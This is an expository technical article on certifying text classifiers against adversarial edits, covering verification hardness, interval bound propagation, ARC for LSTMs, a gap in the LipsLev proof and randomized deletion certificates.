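Complexity theory makes it unlikely that any method could certify every neural network quickly. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A polynomial-time method for one of them would give polynomial-time methods for all the others, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

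*Reluplex* (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A ReLU is a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. If we knew which units output zero, the network would be a linear calculation and easy to analyse. But 300 units have $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible combinations of zero and non-zero outputs.

*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) points out and repairs flaws in the early proofs, but finds no reason to doubt the claim itself. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) had shown that the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with a single layer.

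Those results allow the input to vary over a continuous range. Barceló and colleagues prove one that is closer to text certification: deciding whether at most k flips can change a ReLU network's label is NP-complete. They use the vertex cover problem, which asks whether one can choose at most k towns on a map so that every road has a chosen town at one end or the other. The idea is to turn the map into a classifier:

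- Write one character per town, "1" if we choose the town and "0" if we don't. The original text is all zeros.
- For a road between towns $i$ and $j$, one ReLU computes $\max(0,\,1-x_i-x_j)$. This is 1 if neither town is chosen and 0 otherwise.
- Adding these values for all the roads gives the number of uncovered roads. The classifier changes its label when the number is zero.

An adversary can change the label with $k$ flips exactly when $k$ towns can cover all the roads, so a fast exact certifier would solve vertex cover quickly. The argument extends to insertions and deletions if the classifier gives the original label to every string whose length differs from the input's. A string of the original length with $j$ ones is $j$ edits away from the string of zeros even when insertions and deletions are allowed, so they don't help the adversary.

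Recurrent networks are in general no easier to verify than ordinary ones, because an ordinary network is a recurrent network that runs for a single step. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to show that measuring how many inputs violate a property is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which researchers believe is harder than finding one solution.

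For transformers, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, asked how hard it is to decide whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. They consider encoders, the type of transformer that BERT is. The answer depends on the restrictions:

| Texts and arithmetic | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Any length, unlimited precision | undecidable: no algorithm can always give the right answer |
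| Length limit written as a row of tally marks | NP-complete |
| Length limit written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Any length, fixed number of bits per value | decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME is like NP but allows exponential time for checking a solution. The notation for the limit matters because complexity theory measures time against the length of the problem's description. A limit of one million takes 20 binary digits or a million tally marks.

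Bergsträßer and colleagues have since proved that the same question is EXPSPACE-complete for their idealised transformers. Under standard assumptions, any algorithm therefore needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

The most alarming of these results don't apply to edit balls. The proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues depends on extremely long texts, but a string within k edits of a 100-character text has at most $100+k$ characters. Certification starts from a text written out in full, so the tally-mark row is the closest match. Certification is also decidable, because the ball is finite.

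### Small budgets and trained networks

NP-completeness concerns edit budgets k that can grow with the text. If k is fixed at 2 or 3, an exhaustive check takes polynomial time, because the number of strings within k edits grows roughly like $(nq)^k$. That is still too slow in practice. A better method would have a running time in which the exponent of the text's length doesn't depend on k.

This is sometimes possible, as with vertex cover. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 towns out of 100, but a known method takes time proportional to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ multiplied by the size of the map. Researchers don't expect such a method for every NP-complete problem. Barceló and colleagues show that finding k flips is hard in this sense too, for networks with six or more layers and weights of limited precision. A small budget therefore probably doesn't make exact certification easy for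 every network.

However, these are all worst-case results. Under the usual assumptions, they rule out a method that is fast for every network, but the networks in the proofs are built to encode hard puzzles. A network trained to recognise spam might be much easier to verify. *Reluplex* gives some evidence for this. Its algorithm postpones the choice between a unit's two modes for as long as possible and often never has to make it. It proved several properties of networks designed for use on aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs, even though trying all $10^{90}$ combinations of modes was infeasible.

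There is much less evidence of this kind for transformers. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe them as largely out of reach of verification, despite substantial progress on simpler networks. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) finds only a few works on verifying transformers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automatic solvers to prove claims about small circuits inside transformers, but explicitly does not attempt to verify whole language models.

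Interval bound propagation gives up exactness and merges states that are merely close, though the resulting ranges may be too wide to prove anything.

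## Why do insertions and deletions break interval bound propagation?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in a network's calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. If the final range for the margin lies entirely above zero, the label can't change. One calculation can cover a trillion strings if the input ranges cover all of them.

For substitutions, researchers have found starting ranges that are wide enough to be sound and narrow enough to be useful. Their method relies on each edit leaving the rest of the text in place. Insertions and deletions shift the text that follows them, so with two or more edits the method can certify texts that aren't robust.

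### Ranges through a small network

Suppose a network represents a text by two numbers, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, and the permitted edits can move each by up to 1. The starting ranges are then [0, 2] and [1, 3]. Together they form a box, which contains every pair $(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1$ in the first range and $x_2$ in the second.

An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. To find the smallest possible value of a weighted sum, take the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. For the largest value, do the opposite. If the inputs lie between $\ell$ and $u$, the outputs lie between

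$$\ell' = W^{+}\ell + W^{-}u + b \quad\text{and}\quad u' = W^{+}u + W^{-}\ell + b,$$

where $W^{+}$ contains only the positive weights, $W^{-}$ only the negative ones, and $b$ the constants. A ReLU layer is easier, because a larger input never gives a smaller output. Applying the ReLU to both ends of a range gives the new range.

Let the network compute $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, with a margin of $h_2 - h_1 - 0.5$.

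| Quantity | Value for the original text | Range |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2$ | −1 | [−3, 1] |
| $h_1$ | 0 | [0, 1] |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 3 | [1, 5] |
| $h_2$ | 3 | [1, 5] |
| margin | 2.5 | [−0.5, 4.5] |

The margin's range extends below zero, so IBP gives no certificate, even though the lowest margin in the box is 0.5, at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. IBP got −0.5 by combining $h_2 = 1$, which requires $x_1 = 0$, with $h_1 = 1$, which requires $x_1 = 2$. It allows this impossible combination because it keeps a range for each number but doesn't track how the numbers depend on each other.

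A smaller box reduces this problem. If the edits could move each input by only 0.5, the lower limit on the margin would be 1.5 and the text would be certified. More layers make the problem worse, since each one starts from ranges that may already be too wide. Huang and colleagues, who brought IBP to text classification in 2019, used networks with few layers and expected looser bounds in deeper ones.

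### A box around a text contains too much

Character-level networks first convert each character into an embedding. In the networks that Huang and colleagues trained, this is a list of 150 numbers, so a 100-character text becomes 15,000 numbers. To certify the text against one substitution, we could find the smallest and largest value each number takes across all permitted strings, and use these ranges as the starting box.

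The substitution could change any of the 100 characters, so every position gets a range wide enough for every character. A box allows all the positions to vary at once, so it contains all 95¹⁰⁰ strings of that length (about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷), although only 9,401 are within one substitution of the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that this makes verification impossible. Only a classifier that gave every 100-character text the same label could be certified.

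Allowing only key typos doesn't solve the problem. If a sentence has 205 characters that can each be replaced by the character on one adjacent key, a box that covers every version with a single typo also contains the version with all 205. For synonyms, the box may be small enough to be useful, because each word has only a few permitted replacements and their embeddings may be close together.

### Stretching the one-edit hull

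Huang and colleagues start from a smaller shape than the box, the convex hull of the inputs for the original text and every string one substitution away from it. This hull is the set of all weighted averages of those points. To cover up to $k$ substitutions, they stretch the hull by a factor of $k$, keeping the original text's point fixed.

For example, suppose the symbols are the digits 1 to 9, each digit is its own embedding, and the text is (1, 2, 3, 4). Substituting one symbol can give (9, 2, 3, 4) or (1, 9, 3, 4). Stretching by 2 moves these points twice as far from the original, to (17, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 16, 3, 4). Neither is a real text, but their midpoint is (9, 9, 3, 4), which is the text with both substitutions.

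This works for any number of substitutions at different positions. Let $x$ be the original input and $p_1, \dots, p_k$ the inputs with one of the substitutions each. Each substitution changes only the numbers for its own position, so the changes add up, and the input with all $k$ substitutions is

$$x + \sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i - x) \;=\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[x + k\,(p_i - x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average of corners of the stretched hull, so the input lies inside the hull. If there are fewer than $k$ substitutions, the remaining terms in the average are copies of $x$.

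The stretched hull is still larger than necessary, but much smaller than the box. For example, if the network adds up the four digits, the largest total with two substitutions is 25, from (9, 9, 3, 4). The largest total is 26 in the stretched hull and 36 in the box.

IBP can't use the hull directly, because its rules work on ranges. But a weighted sum over a hull always takes its largest and smallest values at corners. Huang and colleagues therefore run the first layer on every corner of the stretched hull and record the smallest and largest value of each output. They then use the ordinary IBP rules for the remaining layers.

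The number of corners doesn't depend on $k$. If any character in the 100-character text can be substituted, there are 9,401 corners, while 134 billion strings lie within three substitutions. Huang and colleagues count two passes through the network, one for the lower limits and one for the upper. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that the first part of the network also needs a pass for each one-edit string, which matters more when there are tens of thousands of these strings.

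### Training for narrow ranges

Even with the stretched hull, the ranges in an ordinary network are usually too wide to certify much. Huang and colleagues found that IBP could verify far more if training took the ranges into account.

For each training text, they compute worst-case scores by giving the correct class the lowest score in its range and every other class the highest score in its range. They then train the network to choose the correct class on both the ordinary and the worst-case scores. At first only the ordinary scores count. The weight on the worst-case scores then rises steadily to 75%, so the network learns the task before it has to become verifiable.

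The results below are for up to three changes on SST and two on AG News. The last column comes from exhaustive checks, so it measures the networks' actual robustness, not how much IBP could prove.

| Test | Training | Clean accuracy | Exhaustive check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, key typos | normal | 79.8% | 10.3% |
| | with IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| SST, synonyms | normal | 84.8% | 69.8% |
| | with IBP | 81.7% | 76.5% |
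| AG News, key typos | normal | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| | with IBP | 87.6% | 87.1% |

On SST typos, the network lost 5.6 points of clean accuracy and gained almost 63 points of true robustness. Nearly every sentence it classified correctly was still classified correctly under every possible set of three typos. IBP proved most of this robustness. Huang and colleagues describe its bounds on AG News as very tight compared with the exhaustive results.

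The choice of embeddings also affects how many examples IBP can verify. In the word-level experiments, Huang and colleagues tried embeddings that place synonyms closer together, which makes the hull smaller. The number of verified examples rose by up to 33.2%, with the largest gain for an ordinary network and one synonym swap.

These are good results for substitutions, and the method can also handle some other edits. Zhang and colleagues (2020) extended the stretched hull to any change that preserves the text's length, such as swapping two neighbouring characters, and proved that the extension is sound if no two changes overlap.

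The condition is necessary. In the text (1, 2, 3, 4), swapping the first pair and the last pair gives (2, 1, 4, 3), which lies in the hull of single swaps stretched by a factor of 2. Moving the 1 two places to the right also takes two swaps, but both involve the 1, and the result, (2, 3, 1, 4), lies outside that stretched hull.

Soundness doesn't guarantee narrow ranges either. When Zhang and colleagues trained an SST-2 network against one swap and one key typo using only the hull, accuracy under an exhaustive check rose from 23.0% to 47.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 77.0% to 58.8%.

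Zhang and colleagues used the hull only for substitutions. They handled insertions and deletions by searching for damaging ones during training, then putting a hull around each result. With a full search, accuracy on SST-2 under one insertion and one key substitution rose from 24.4% to 55.2%. The method couldn't certify this robustness, so they had to check every string to measure it.

### Two insertions outside the hull

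A network with a fixed number of inputs needs a rule for handling texts of different lengths. A common one is to fill empty positions with zeros and cut off whatever doesn't fit. With this rule, we can form the hull of all one-edit inputs, including those with an insertion or deletion. The hull is sound at $k = 1$ because it is built to contain every permitted string, but stretching it to cover $k = 2$ can miss some.

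The earlier example text, (1, 2, 3, 4), has four positions, each holding a number from 1 to 9. We score a text as the sum of its first two numbers minus the sum of its last two, which gives −4 for the original. The table shows how far each kind of edit can raise the score.

| Most damaging single edit | Input | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution: 1 becomes 9 | (9, 2, 3, 4) | 4 | +8 |
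| Insertion: 9 at the front | (9, 1, 2, 3) | 5 | +9 |
| Deletion: the 1 | (2, 3, 4, 0) | 1 | +5 |

No single edit raises the score by more than 9, so no point in the hull stretched by 2 scores more than 18 above the original input. But inserting 9 twice at the front gives (9, 9, 1, 2), which scores 15, a rise of 19. This input therefore lies outside the stretched hull.

The second insertion breaks the limit. It raises the score by 10, from 5 to 15, and no single edit to the original text could raise it that much. The first insertion had already moved the other symbols, so the second acted on a different text.

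The stretched hull can therefore produce a false certificate. Suppose the margin is 14.5 minus the score, so the original text has a margin of 18.5. The stretched hull gives a lower limit of 18.5 − 18 = 0.5, which certifies the text for two edits. But on (9, 9, 1, 2) the margin is −0.5, and the label changes. The interval rules don't cause this error, because they are exact for a single weighted sum of separate inputs. Cutting the text to four positions doesn't cause it either. Six positions would fit both insertions, but a score that ignored the last two positions would give the same numbers.

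In longer texts the error can be much larger than 1, so a small safety factor won't fix it. Consider a 100-symbol text that repeats 9, 1, 1, 1, and a score that adds up every fourth position starting from the third, all of which contain a 1. An insertion moves 9s one place to the right and a deletion moves them one place to the left, so neither moves a 9 from the original text into a counted position. A single edit can therefore raise the score by at most 8, by putting a new 9 in a counted position. The stretched hull allows a rise of 16 for two edits, but two insertions at the front move all 25 of the original 9s into counted positions and raise the score by 200.

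To cover that string, we'd have to stretch the hull by 25 instead of 2. If we count the filler zero as a symbol, stretching by the length of the text is always enough for a network with that many positions, because substitutions can turn any input into any other of the same length. But the stretched hull would contain every possible input, just as the box did.

A sound method has to account for how an edit can affect a text that earlier edits have already changed. A Lipschitz bound does this by limiting the effect of an edit on every string. IBP can instead treat each pattern of shifts separately or move the ranges to a later point in the network.

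### One alignment at a time

An alignment specifies which symbols an adversary deletes from the text and where the new ones go, but not what the new symbols are. Once we fix an alignment, we know the position of every remaining original symbol. The only unknowns are the inserted symbols and any substitutions, which affect separate positions. We can give each inserted symbol a range that covers the whole alphabet and use the stretched hull for the substitutions.

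This gives a sound procedure. Fill every text with zeros up to length $n+k$, compute the bounds for each alignment, and issue a certificate only if all of them succeed. With $d$ deletions and $i$ insertions, there are $\binom{n}{d}$ ways to choose the deletions and $\binom{n-d+i}{i}$ ways to place the insertions, so the number of alignments is

$$\sum_{d+i\le k}\binom{n}{d}\binom{n-d+i}{i}.$$

The calculated totals for the 100-character text are far below the number of strings:

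| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignments | 202 | 20,303 | 1.35 million |
| Strings in the ball | 18,996 | 180 million | 1.14 trillion |

This saves work by not listing the new symbols, but the number of alignments still grows roughly like $(2n)^k/k!$, so a 1,000-character text has about 1.3 billion alignments at three edits. Each alignment needs its own bounds, and a single one whose ranges are too wide is enough to prevent a certificate.

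We could avoid the repetition by putting one box around all the alignments, but that would discard the information the method depends on. If the adversary can delete at most one character, a 100-character text with no two neighbouring characters equal has 101 variants, counting the original. In each variant, every position holds either its original character or the next one. A box would let all 100 positions vary independently, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Most of these mix shifted and unshifted characters in ways that no single deletion could produce.

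### Ranges after the pooling layer

Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that IBP can't verify edit-distance constraints because it needs inputs of fixed length. Ranges for the input itself do have this limit, but many networks later condense a text of any length into a fixed number of values, and ranges for those values don't require the text to have a fixed length.

In the networks that Abad Rocamora and colleagues studied, this point is the pooling layer. A convolutional layer computes 100 numbers for each window of the text, and the pooling layer adds up each of these numbers across all windows. The result is always a list of 100 totals, so an insertion changes some of the totals but not the length of the list.

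They used this to adapt IBP to all three kinds of edit. They ran the network up to the pooling layer on every string within one edit of the input, recorded the smallest and largest value of each of the 100 totals, and applied the interval rules to the rest of the network. This is sound at $k = 1$ because the ranges cover every string. But it saves almost no computation, because most of the network's computation happens before the pooling layer.

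The next table compares their IBP results with those of the exhaustive check. For each dataset, it shows the network variant on which IBP verified the largest share of that variant's robust texts.

| Dataset | IBP verified | Time per text | Exhaustive check | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 27.77% | 16.8 s | 47.87% | 16.2 s |
| SST-2 | 33.94% | 2.9 s | 39.68% | 2.3 s |
| IMDB | 61.50% | 138 s | 67.43% | 130 s |
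| Fake-News | 91.33% | 990 s | 92.00% | 979 s |

On the AG News variant with the best clean accuracy, IBP verified 29.10% of the texts in 31.5 seconds each, while the exhaustive check found 62.07% to be robust in 29.1 seconds each. IBP was slower in all twelve comparisons across the four datasets and never verified a larger share, so there is no reason to prefer it to checking every string at one edit.

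The low verified accuracies on AG News come from networks that Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained for their own Lipschitz method, so these results don't show how well IBP could do with networks trained for it. They considered IBP training impractical because each text has far more one-edit strings than the texts in the 2019 experiments.

Rescaling the ranges to cover two edits would be unsound here too. Suppose one of the 100 totals counts how often two exclamation marks appear in a row. If the text contains no exclamation marks, a single edit can add only one, so the total stays at zero for every string within one edit. Rescaling a range that contains only zero leaves it unchanged, but two insertions can produce "!!" and raise the total to 1. We'd have to compute the ranges from all strings within two edits, which the method was meant to avoid.

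### Ranges for a recurrent network's state

A recurrent network's state is also a fixed-size summary of the text. The network updates this state one symbol at a time, so we can compute the ranges step by step without running the network on each string.

*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) introduces such a method, called ARC, for long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a common type of recurrent network. ARC keeps a separate set of ranges for each combination of three values: how many symbols of the original text it has processed, how long the edited text is so far, and how often each kind of change has occurred. It merges states that share these values by taking the smallest ranges that contain them, whereas an exact search can merge only identical states.

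In a toy example, the network's state is a single number that starts at 0. For each symbol it reads, the network halves the state and then adds the symbol. The text is (1, 2, 3), and the adversary may either delete one symbol or insert one digit from 1 to 9.

| Symbols used up | No edit | One deletion | One insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – | [1, 9] |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | [1.5, 9.5] |
| 1, 2 | 2.5 | [1, 2] | [2.25, 10.25] |
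| 1, 2, 3 | 4.25 | [2.5, 4] | [3.125, 11.125] |

The range [2.5, 4] at the end of the deletion column covers two cases. If the deletion came earlier, the state was between 1 and 2, and reading the 3 takes it to between 3.5 and 4. If the adversary deletes the 3, the state stays at 2.5. Computing each entry requires only the entries in the row above and, for an insertion, the unedited state in its own row. Shifts cause no difficulty because each update depends on the current state and the symbol being read, not on the symbol's position in the edited text.

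Merging can add states that no string produces. Zhang and colleagues give the example of merging [1, 2] with [10, 12], which results in [1, 12] and so also includes the values between 2 and 10. The rules for the LSTM itself loosen the bounds further. But with merging, the number of network steps grows only in proportion to the length of the text, if the permitted changes stay the same.

ARC permits changes from a list of rules, each of which can apply a set number of times. In principle a rule can replace any short pattern with any other, but the main experiments used only three kinds of word change: deleting a stop word (such as "the" or "to"), repeating a word, and replacing a word with a synonym. The next table gives the results for an LSTM on SST-2, with up to two changes of each kind listed.

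| Permitted changes | Training | Clean accuracy | Exhaustive check | Verified by ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-word deletions and synonyms | normal | 84.6% | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| | with ARC | 82.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Repeated words and synonyms | normal | 84.6% | 55.1% | 0.5% |
| | with ARC | 80.2% | 64.0% | 55.4% |
| Stop-word deletions and repeated words | normal | 84.6% | 65.2% | 1.2% |
| | with ARC | 82.6% | 74.6% | 69.4% |

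The last two rows involve no substitutions, yet ARC verified 69.4% of the sentences, only 5 percentage points below the share that were truly robust. Intervals can therefore handle changes in length. As with the stretched hull, the result depended mostly on how the network was trained. ARC could prove almost nothing about normally trained networks, although more than half of the test sentences were robust.

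The method did less well on tree-shaped LSTMs, which combine words according to the sentence's grammar. When words could be repeated or replaced with synonyms, 37.6% of the sentences were robust after ARC training, but ARC verified only 17.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the first kind of LSTM with larger budgets. They took the network trained on two repeated words and two synonyms, and allowed between one and five of each.

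| Changes allowed of each kind | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified by ARC | 63.7% | 55.4% | 49.5% | 45.0% | 41.7% |
| Exhaustive check | 67.3% | 64.0% | 61.9% | not feasible | not feasible |
| Accuracy under HotFlip | 71.2% | 70.0% | 68.9% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

With five changes of each kind, a sentence could have about 10 billion variants, and ARC still certified 41.7% of the test set. Certifying the whole set took 3.6 minutes on average on one graphics processor. As the number of changes rose from one to three of each kind, the gap between ARC and the exhaustive check grew from under 4 points to more than 12. Much of the later decline in verified accuracy may therefore come from wider ranges rather than a less robust network.

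Narrower ranges are possible but take longer to compute. On a normally trained network, POPQORN, an earlier method for recurrent networks, certified 28% of 100 sampled sentences against up to three synonym swaps, compared with 5% for ARC. But it took 12.7 minutes per sentence, while ARC took 0.17 seconds. On the network trained with ARC, POPQORN certified only 22% of the sentences, compared with 67% for ARC, and crashed on 45%.

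### From word changes to character edits

The changes in these experiments are much more limited than arbitrary edits. A repeated word is an insertion, but the adversary doesn't choose the word, and only stop words can be deleted. In the toy network, one deletion gives a final range of width 1.5, while one insertion gives a range of width 8, because the inserted digit could be anything from 1 to 9. Every freely chosen character would widen an LSTM's ranges in a similar way.

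Covering the whole edit ball would also take additional rules because, in ARC, two changes can't affect overlapping parts of the text. For example, a rule that inserts one character after an existing one can't insert two in the same place.

Keeping the ranges narrow while the network reads 100 characters is probably a harder problem than computing time. There are 20 ways to divide up to three edits among insertions, deletions and substitutions. Storing one set of ranges for each of these at each of 101 positions in the 100-character text takes only 2,020 sets.

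*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) used intervals to train an LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an adversary could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences because it had learned to remember the first word and ignore the words in between. This small experiment gives some reason for optimism, but the sequences had at most ten words, their length was fixed, and a real classifier can't ignore most of its text.

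Results on longer calculations are less encouraging. *STR-Cert* (2024) certifies systems that read text in images, where the adversary changes pixels, not characters. Some of these systems use an LSTM to produce text one character at a time. The bounds lose precision at every step, so longer words are harder to certify. A system that predicts all characters in parallel avoids this problem, and the share of its predictions that could be certified fell less steeply as the permitted pixel changes grew.

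## How many edits do existing certificates cover?

Two methods aim to certify a text against insertions, deletions and substitutions together without listing every edited version. LipsLev limits how much one character edit can change the classifier's margin. Its reported verified accuracy at two edits ranges from under 2% on short film reviews to about 75% on news articles. However, its proof has a gap for insertions and deletions. Randomized deletion takes a vote over copies of the text with words missing, and it certifies a typical text against two to eight word edits, depending on the dataset.

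### Limiting the effect of one edit

LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, relies on a number $G$ such that no single edit to any text moves the margin by more than $G$. The certified radius is therefore the margin divided by $G$, rounded down:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{m(x)}{G} \right\rfloor$$

With more than two classes, each rival has its own margin and its own $G$, and the smallest result counts.

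To find $G$, Abad Rocamora and colleagues follow an edit through the network layer by layer. Edit distance compares sequences of symbols, but the inner layers produce sequences of vectors, so the researchers measure changes there with the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty). This distance is computed by aligning two sequences, possibly leaving some vectors unmatched. Each matched pair adds the distance between its two vectors, and each unmatched vector adds its own length. The ERP distance is the smallest total over all possible alignments.

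For example, the sequences (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2) have an ERP distance of 3, because leaving the 3 unmatched adds 3 and the other numbers then line up exactly. Comparing them position by position, with a zero at the end of the shorter one, gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5.

Each layer of the network then contributes a factor to $G$:

- The embedding layer turns one edit into one added, removed or replaced vector. The cost is at most $M(E)$, which is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater.
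- The convolutional layer reads a window of $h$ characters at a time and multiplies the $j$-th vector in the window by a matrix $K_j$. Its factor is the sum of the norms $\|K_j\|$, where the norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector.
- The ReLU and pooling layers never increase the distance, so their factor is 1.
- The last layer contributes $\|w_y - w_c\|$, the size of the difference between its weights for the predicted class $y$ and the rival $c$.

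Multiplying the factors gives

$$G = \|w_y - w_c\| \cdot \left(\sum_{j=1}^{h}\|K_j\|\right) \cdot M(E).$$

Suppose the alphabet has two letters, with embeddings a = 1 and b = −1. A small network adds a zero at each end of the text and averages each pair of neighbouring numbers. It then replaces negative averages with zero and adds up the results. The margin is this total minus 0.5. The two embeddings are 2 apart and the two averaging weights add up to 1, so $G = 2$.

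For the text "aaaaa", the averages are 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, which gives a total of 5 and a margin of 4.5. Dividing by 2 and rounding down gives a certified radius of 2. This radius is exact because two substitutions can produce "ababa", with a margin of 0.5, and three can produce "babab", with a margin of −0.5.

### A gap in the proof

In this small network, an insertion or deletion changes the total by at most 1, well within the limit. With longer windows, the change can exceed the limit. Readers can check the following counterexample by hand.

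Suppose the character a is embedded as 0.5 and b as −0.5. The network has one filter, which spans seven characters and subtracts the last number in its window from the first. The weights 1 and −1 have norms that add up to 2, the embeddings are 1 apart, and the last layer multiplies by 1. According to the formula, no single edit can change the total by more than 2.

In the text "abababababab", every window that lies inside the text starts and ends with the same letter, so it contributes nothing. The windows that extend past either end together contribute 3. Inserting a "b" in the middle gives "abababbababab". Three of the windows inside the text now start with "a" and end with "b", and each contributes 1. The windows that extend past the ends still contribute 3, so one insertion has raised the total from 3 to 6.

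The error is in the step for the convolutional layer. An insertion shifts part of every window that spans it, so it can affect several positions in each of many windows. The proof bounds the effect at each position in the window separately, using the best alignment of the two texts for that position, but the same alignment has to be used for all positions.

For a network with one convolutional layer, comparing the affected windows directly gives a limit that does hold. Pair each window in the old text with the window in the new text that starts at the same character. An insertion changes the $j$-th position in at most $j-1$ of these pairs and leaves one new window unpaired. The margin therefore moves by at most

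$$\|w_y - w_c\| \cdot M(E) \cdot \sum_{j=1}^{h} j\,\|K_j\|.$$

Pairing the windows by their last character gives the same expression with the multipliers in reverse order. The smaller of the two expressions is at most $\frac{h+1}{2}\,G$, which is $3G$ for a window of five characters and $5.5G$ for a window of ten. The same limit applies to deletions.

LipsLev's certificates remain valid for substitutions, where the original limit is correct, but the published proof doesn't support them for insertions or deletions. The counterexample needs a window of at least seven characters, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues used five for SST-2 and ten for the other datasets.

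The error may not have produced any false certificates in the LipsLev experiments. In all twelve comparisons at one edit, LipsLev verified fewer texts than were robust under the exhaustive check. There are no exhaustive results to compare with at two edits.

### What LipsLev reports

The table gives LipsLev's reported results for character edits. For each dataset, it shows the network variant with the highest verified accuracy at two edits. The last column shows how many texts survived the Charmer attack.

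| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Verified, k = 1 | Verified, k = 2 | Charmer, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80% | 38.80% | 13.93% | 46.47% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 18.69% | 1.83% | 26.11% |
| IMDB | 69.57% | 28.73% | 6.80% | 52.20% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% | 79.33% |

The Fake-News row covers only 50 articles, so each article accounts for 2 percentage points. It is also the only row where the certified figure is close to the attack figure. On the other datasets, the two differ by at least 24 points at two edits.

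LipsLev needs only one run of the network per text, which took between 0.001 and 0.02 seconds. This made it practical to test larger budgets on 1,000 Fake-News articles, using a network with a clean accuracy of 95.90%:

| Edit budget | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified accuracy | 88.93% | 75.97% | 38.50% | 24.13% | 15.83% | 7.47% | 4.27% |

These are the largest character budgets that Abad Rocamora and colleagues report, and they depend on the disputed step. Under the corrected limit, a text needs a margin of at least $5.5G$ to be safe from a single insertion. LipsLev gives a text with that margin a radius of 5 or more. By this calculation, the proved accuracy at one edit would fall from 88.93% to between 15.83% and 24.13%. A more careful analysis of the convolutional layer might recover some of the loss.

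The other drawback is lower clean accuracy. After normal training on SST-2, the values of $G$ ranged from 129 to 2,850, far too high to certify anything. To bring $G$ down to 1, Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer's output by that layer's own factor during training. The resulting networks classified only 63% to 67% of validation sentences correctly, compared with 86% to 89% after normal training.

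All the networks in the table have a single convolutional layer. Adding layers lowered both clean and verified accuracy. The standard transformer design has no finite $G$, and most transformers first group characters into tokens, a step for which nobody has worked out a factor. Abad Rocamora and colleagues leave both problems open.

### Why deleting words is enough

Randomized deletion works with any classifier, including a transformer, because its proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works internally. Huang and colleagues developed it in 2023, under the name RS-Del, to certify two-class malware detectors. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues extended it to text and to any number of classes.

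For every copy in the vote, the method deletes each word independently with probability $p$. The method only deletes words, but its certificate also covers insertions and substitutions, because deletion can turn two different texts into the same one.

Suppose an adversary changes "win a free prize now" to "win a fr33 prize now". Whenever the random deletion removes the third word, both messages leave the same words, such as "win prize now", so the base classifier gives them the same label.

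This gives a limit on how far the vote can move. If the adversary substitutes $k$ words, the deletion removes all $k$ of them with probability $p^k$. The votes can differ only in the remaining $1-p^k$ of cases. At worst, the winning label loses all of those votes and the runner-up gains them. Let $a$ be a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote and $b$ an upper bound on the runner-up's. The winner stays ahead as long as

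$$a - (1-p^k) > b + (1-p^k).$$

Solving for $k$ gives the certified radius:

$$\left\lfloor \log_p \frac{2+b-a}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Suppose the deletion rate is 90%, the winner has at least 90% of the votes and the runner-up has at most 6%. After five substitutions, the deletion removes all five changed words in 59% of copies, so the votes can differ only in the other 41%. The winner keeps at least 49% and the runner-up has at most 47%. After six substitutions the guarantee fails, so the certified radius is 5.

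Insertions and deletions work in much the same way. If the adversary adds a word, the two texts can be reduced to the same words only when random deletion removes the added word, and if the adversary removes a word, random deletion has to remove it from the original. Huang and colleagues prove that substitutions are the worst case, so one formula covers every mixture of the three kinds of edit.

They also derive larger radii for adversaries who can make fewer kinds of edit. In the example above, the same votes would certify the text against removing any 17 words, but if the adversary could only add words, the radius would still be 5.

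### The ceiling on the radius

Even a unanimous vote ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) gives a limited radius. The formula becomes $\log_p \frac{1}{2}$, the number of words at which the chance of deleting all of them falls to one half. The radius is therefore at most 3 words for a deletion rate of 80%, 6 for 90%, 13 for 95% and 68 for 99%.

Improving the base classifier cannot raise these limits. The only way to certify more edits with this formula is to delete more words, which makes the text harder to classify. At a deletion rate of 90%, an average AG News item of 38 words shrinks to about four.

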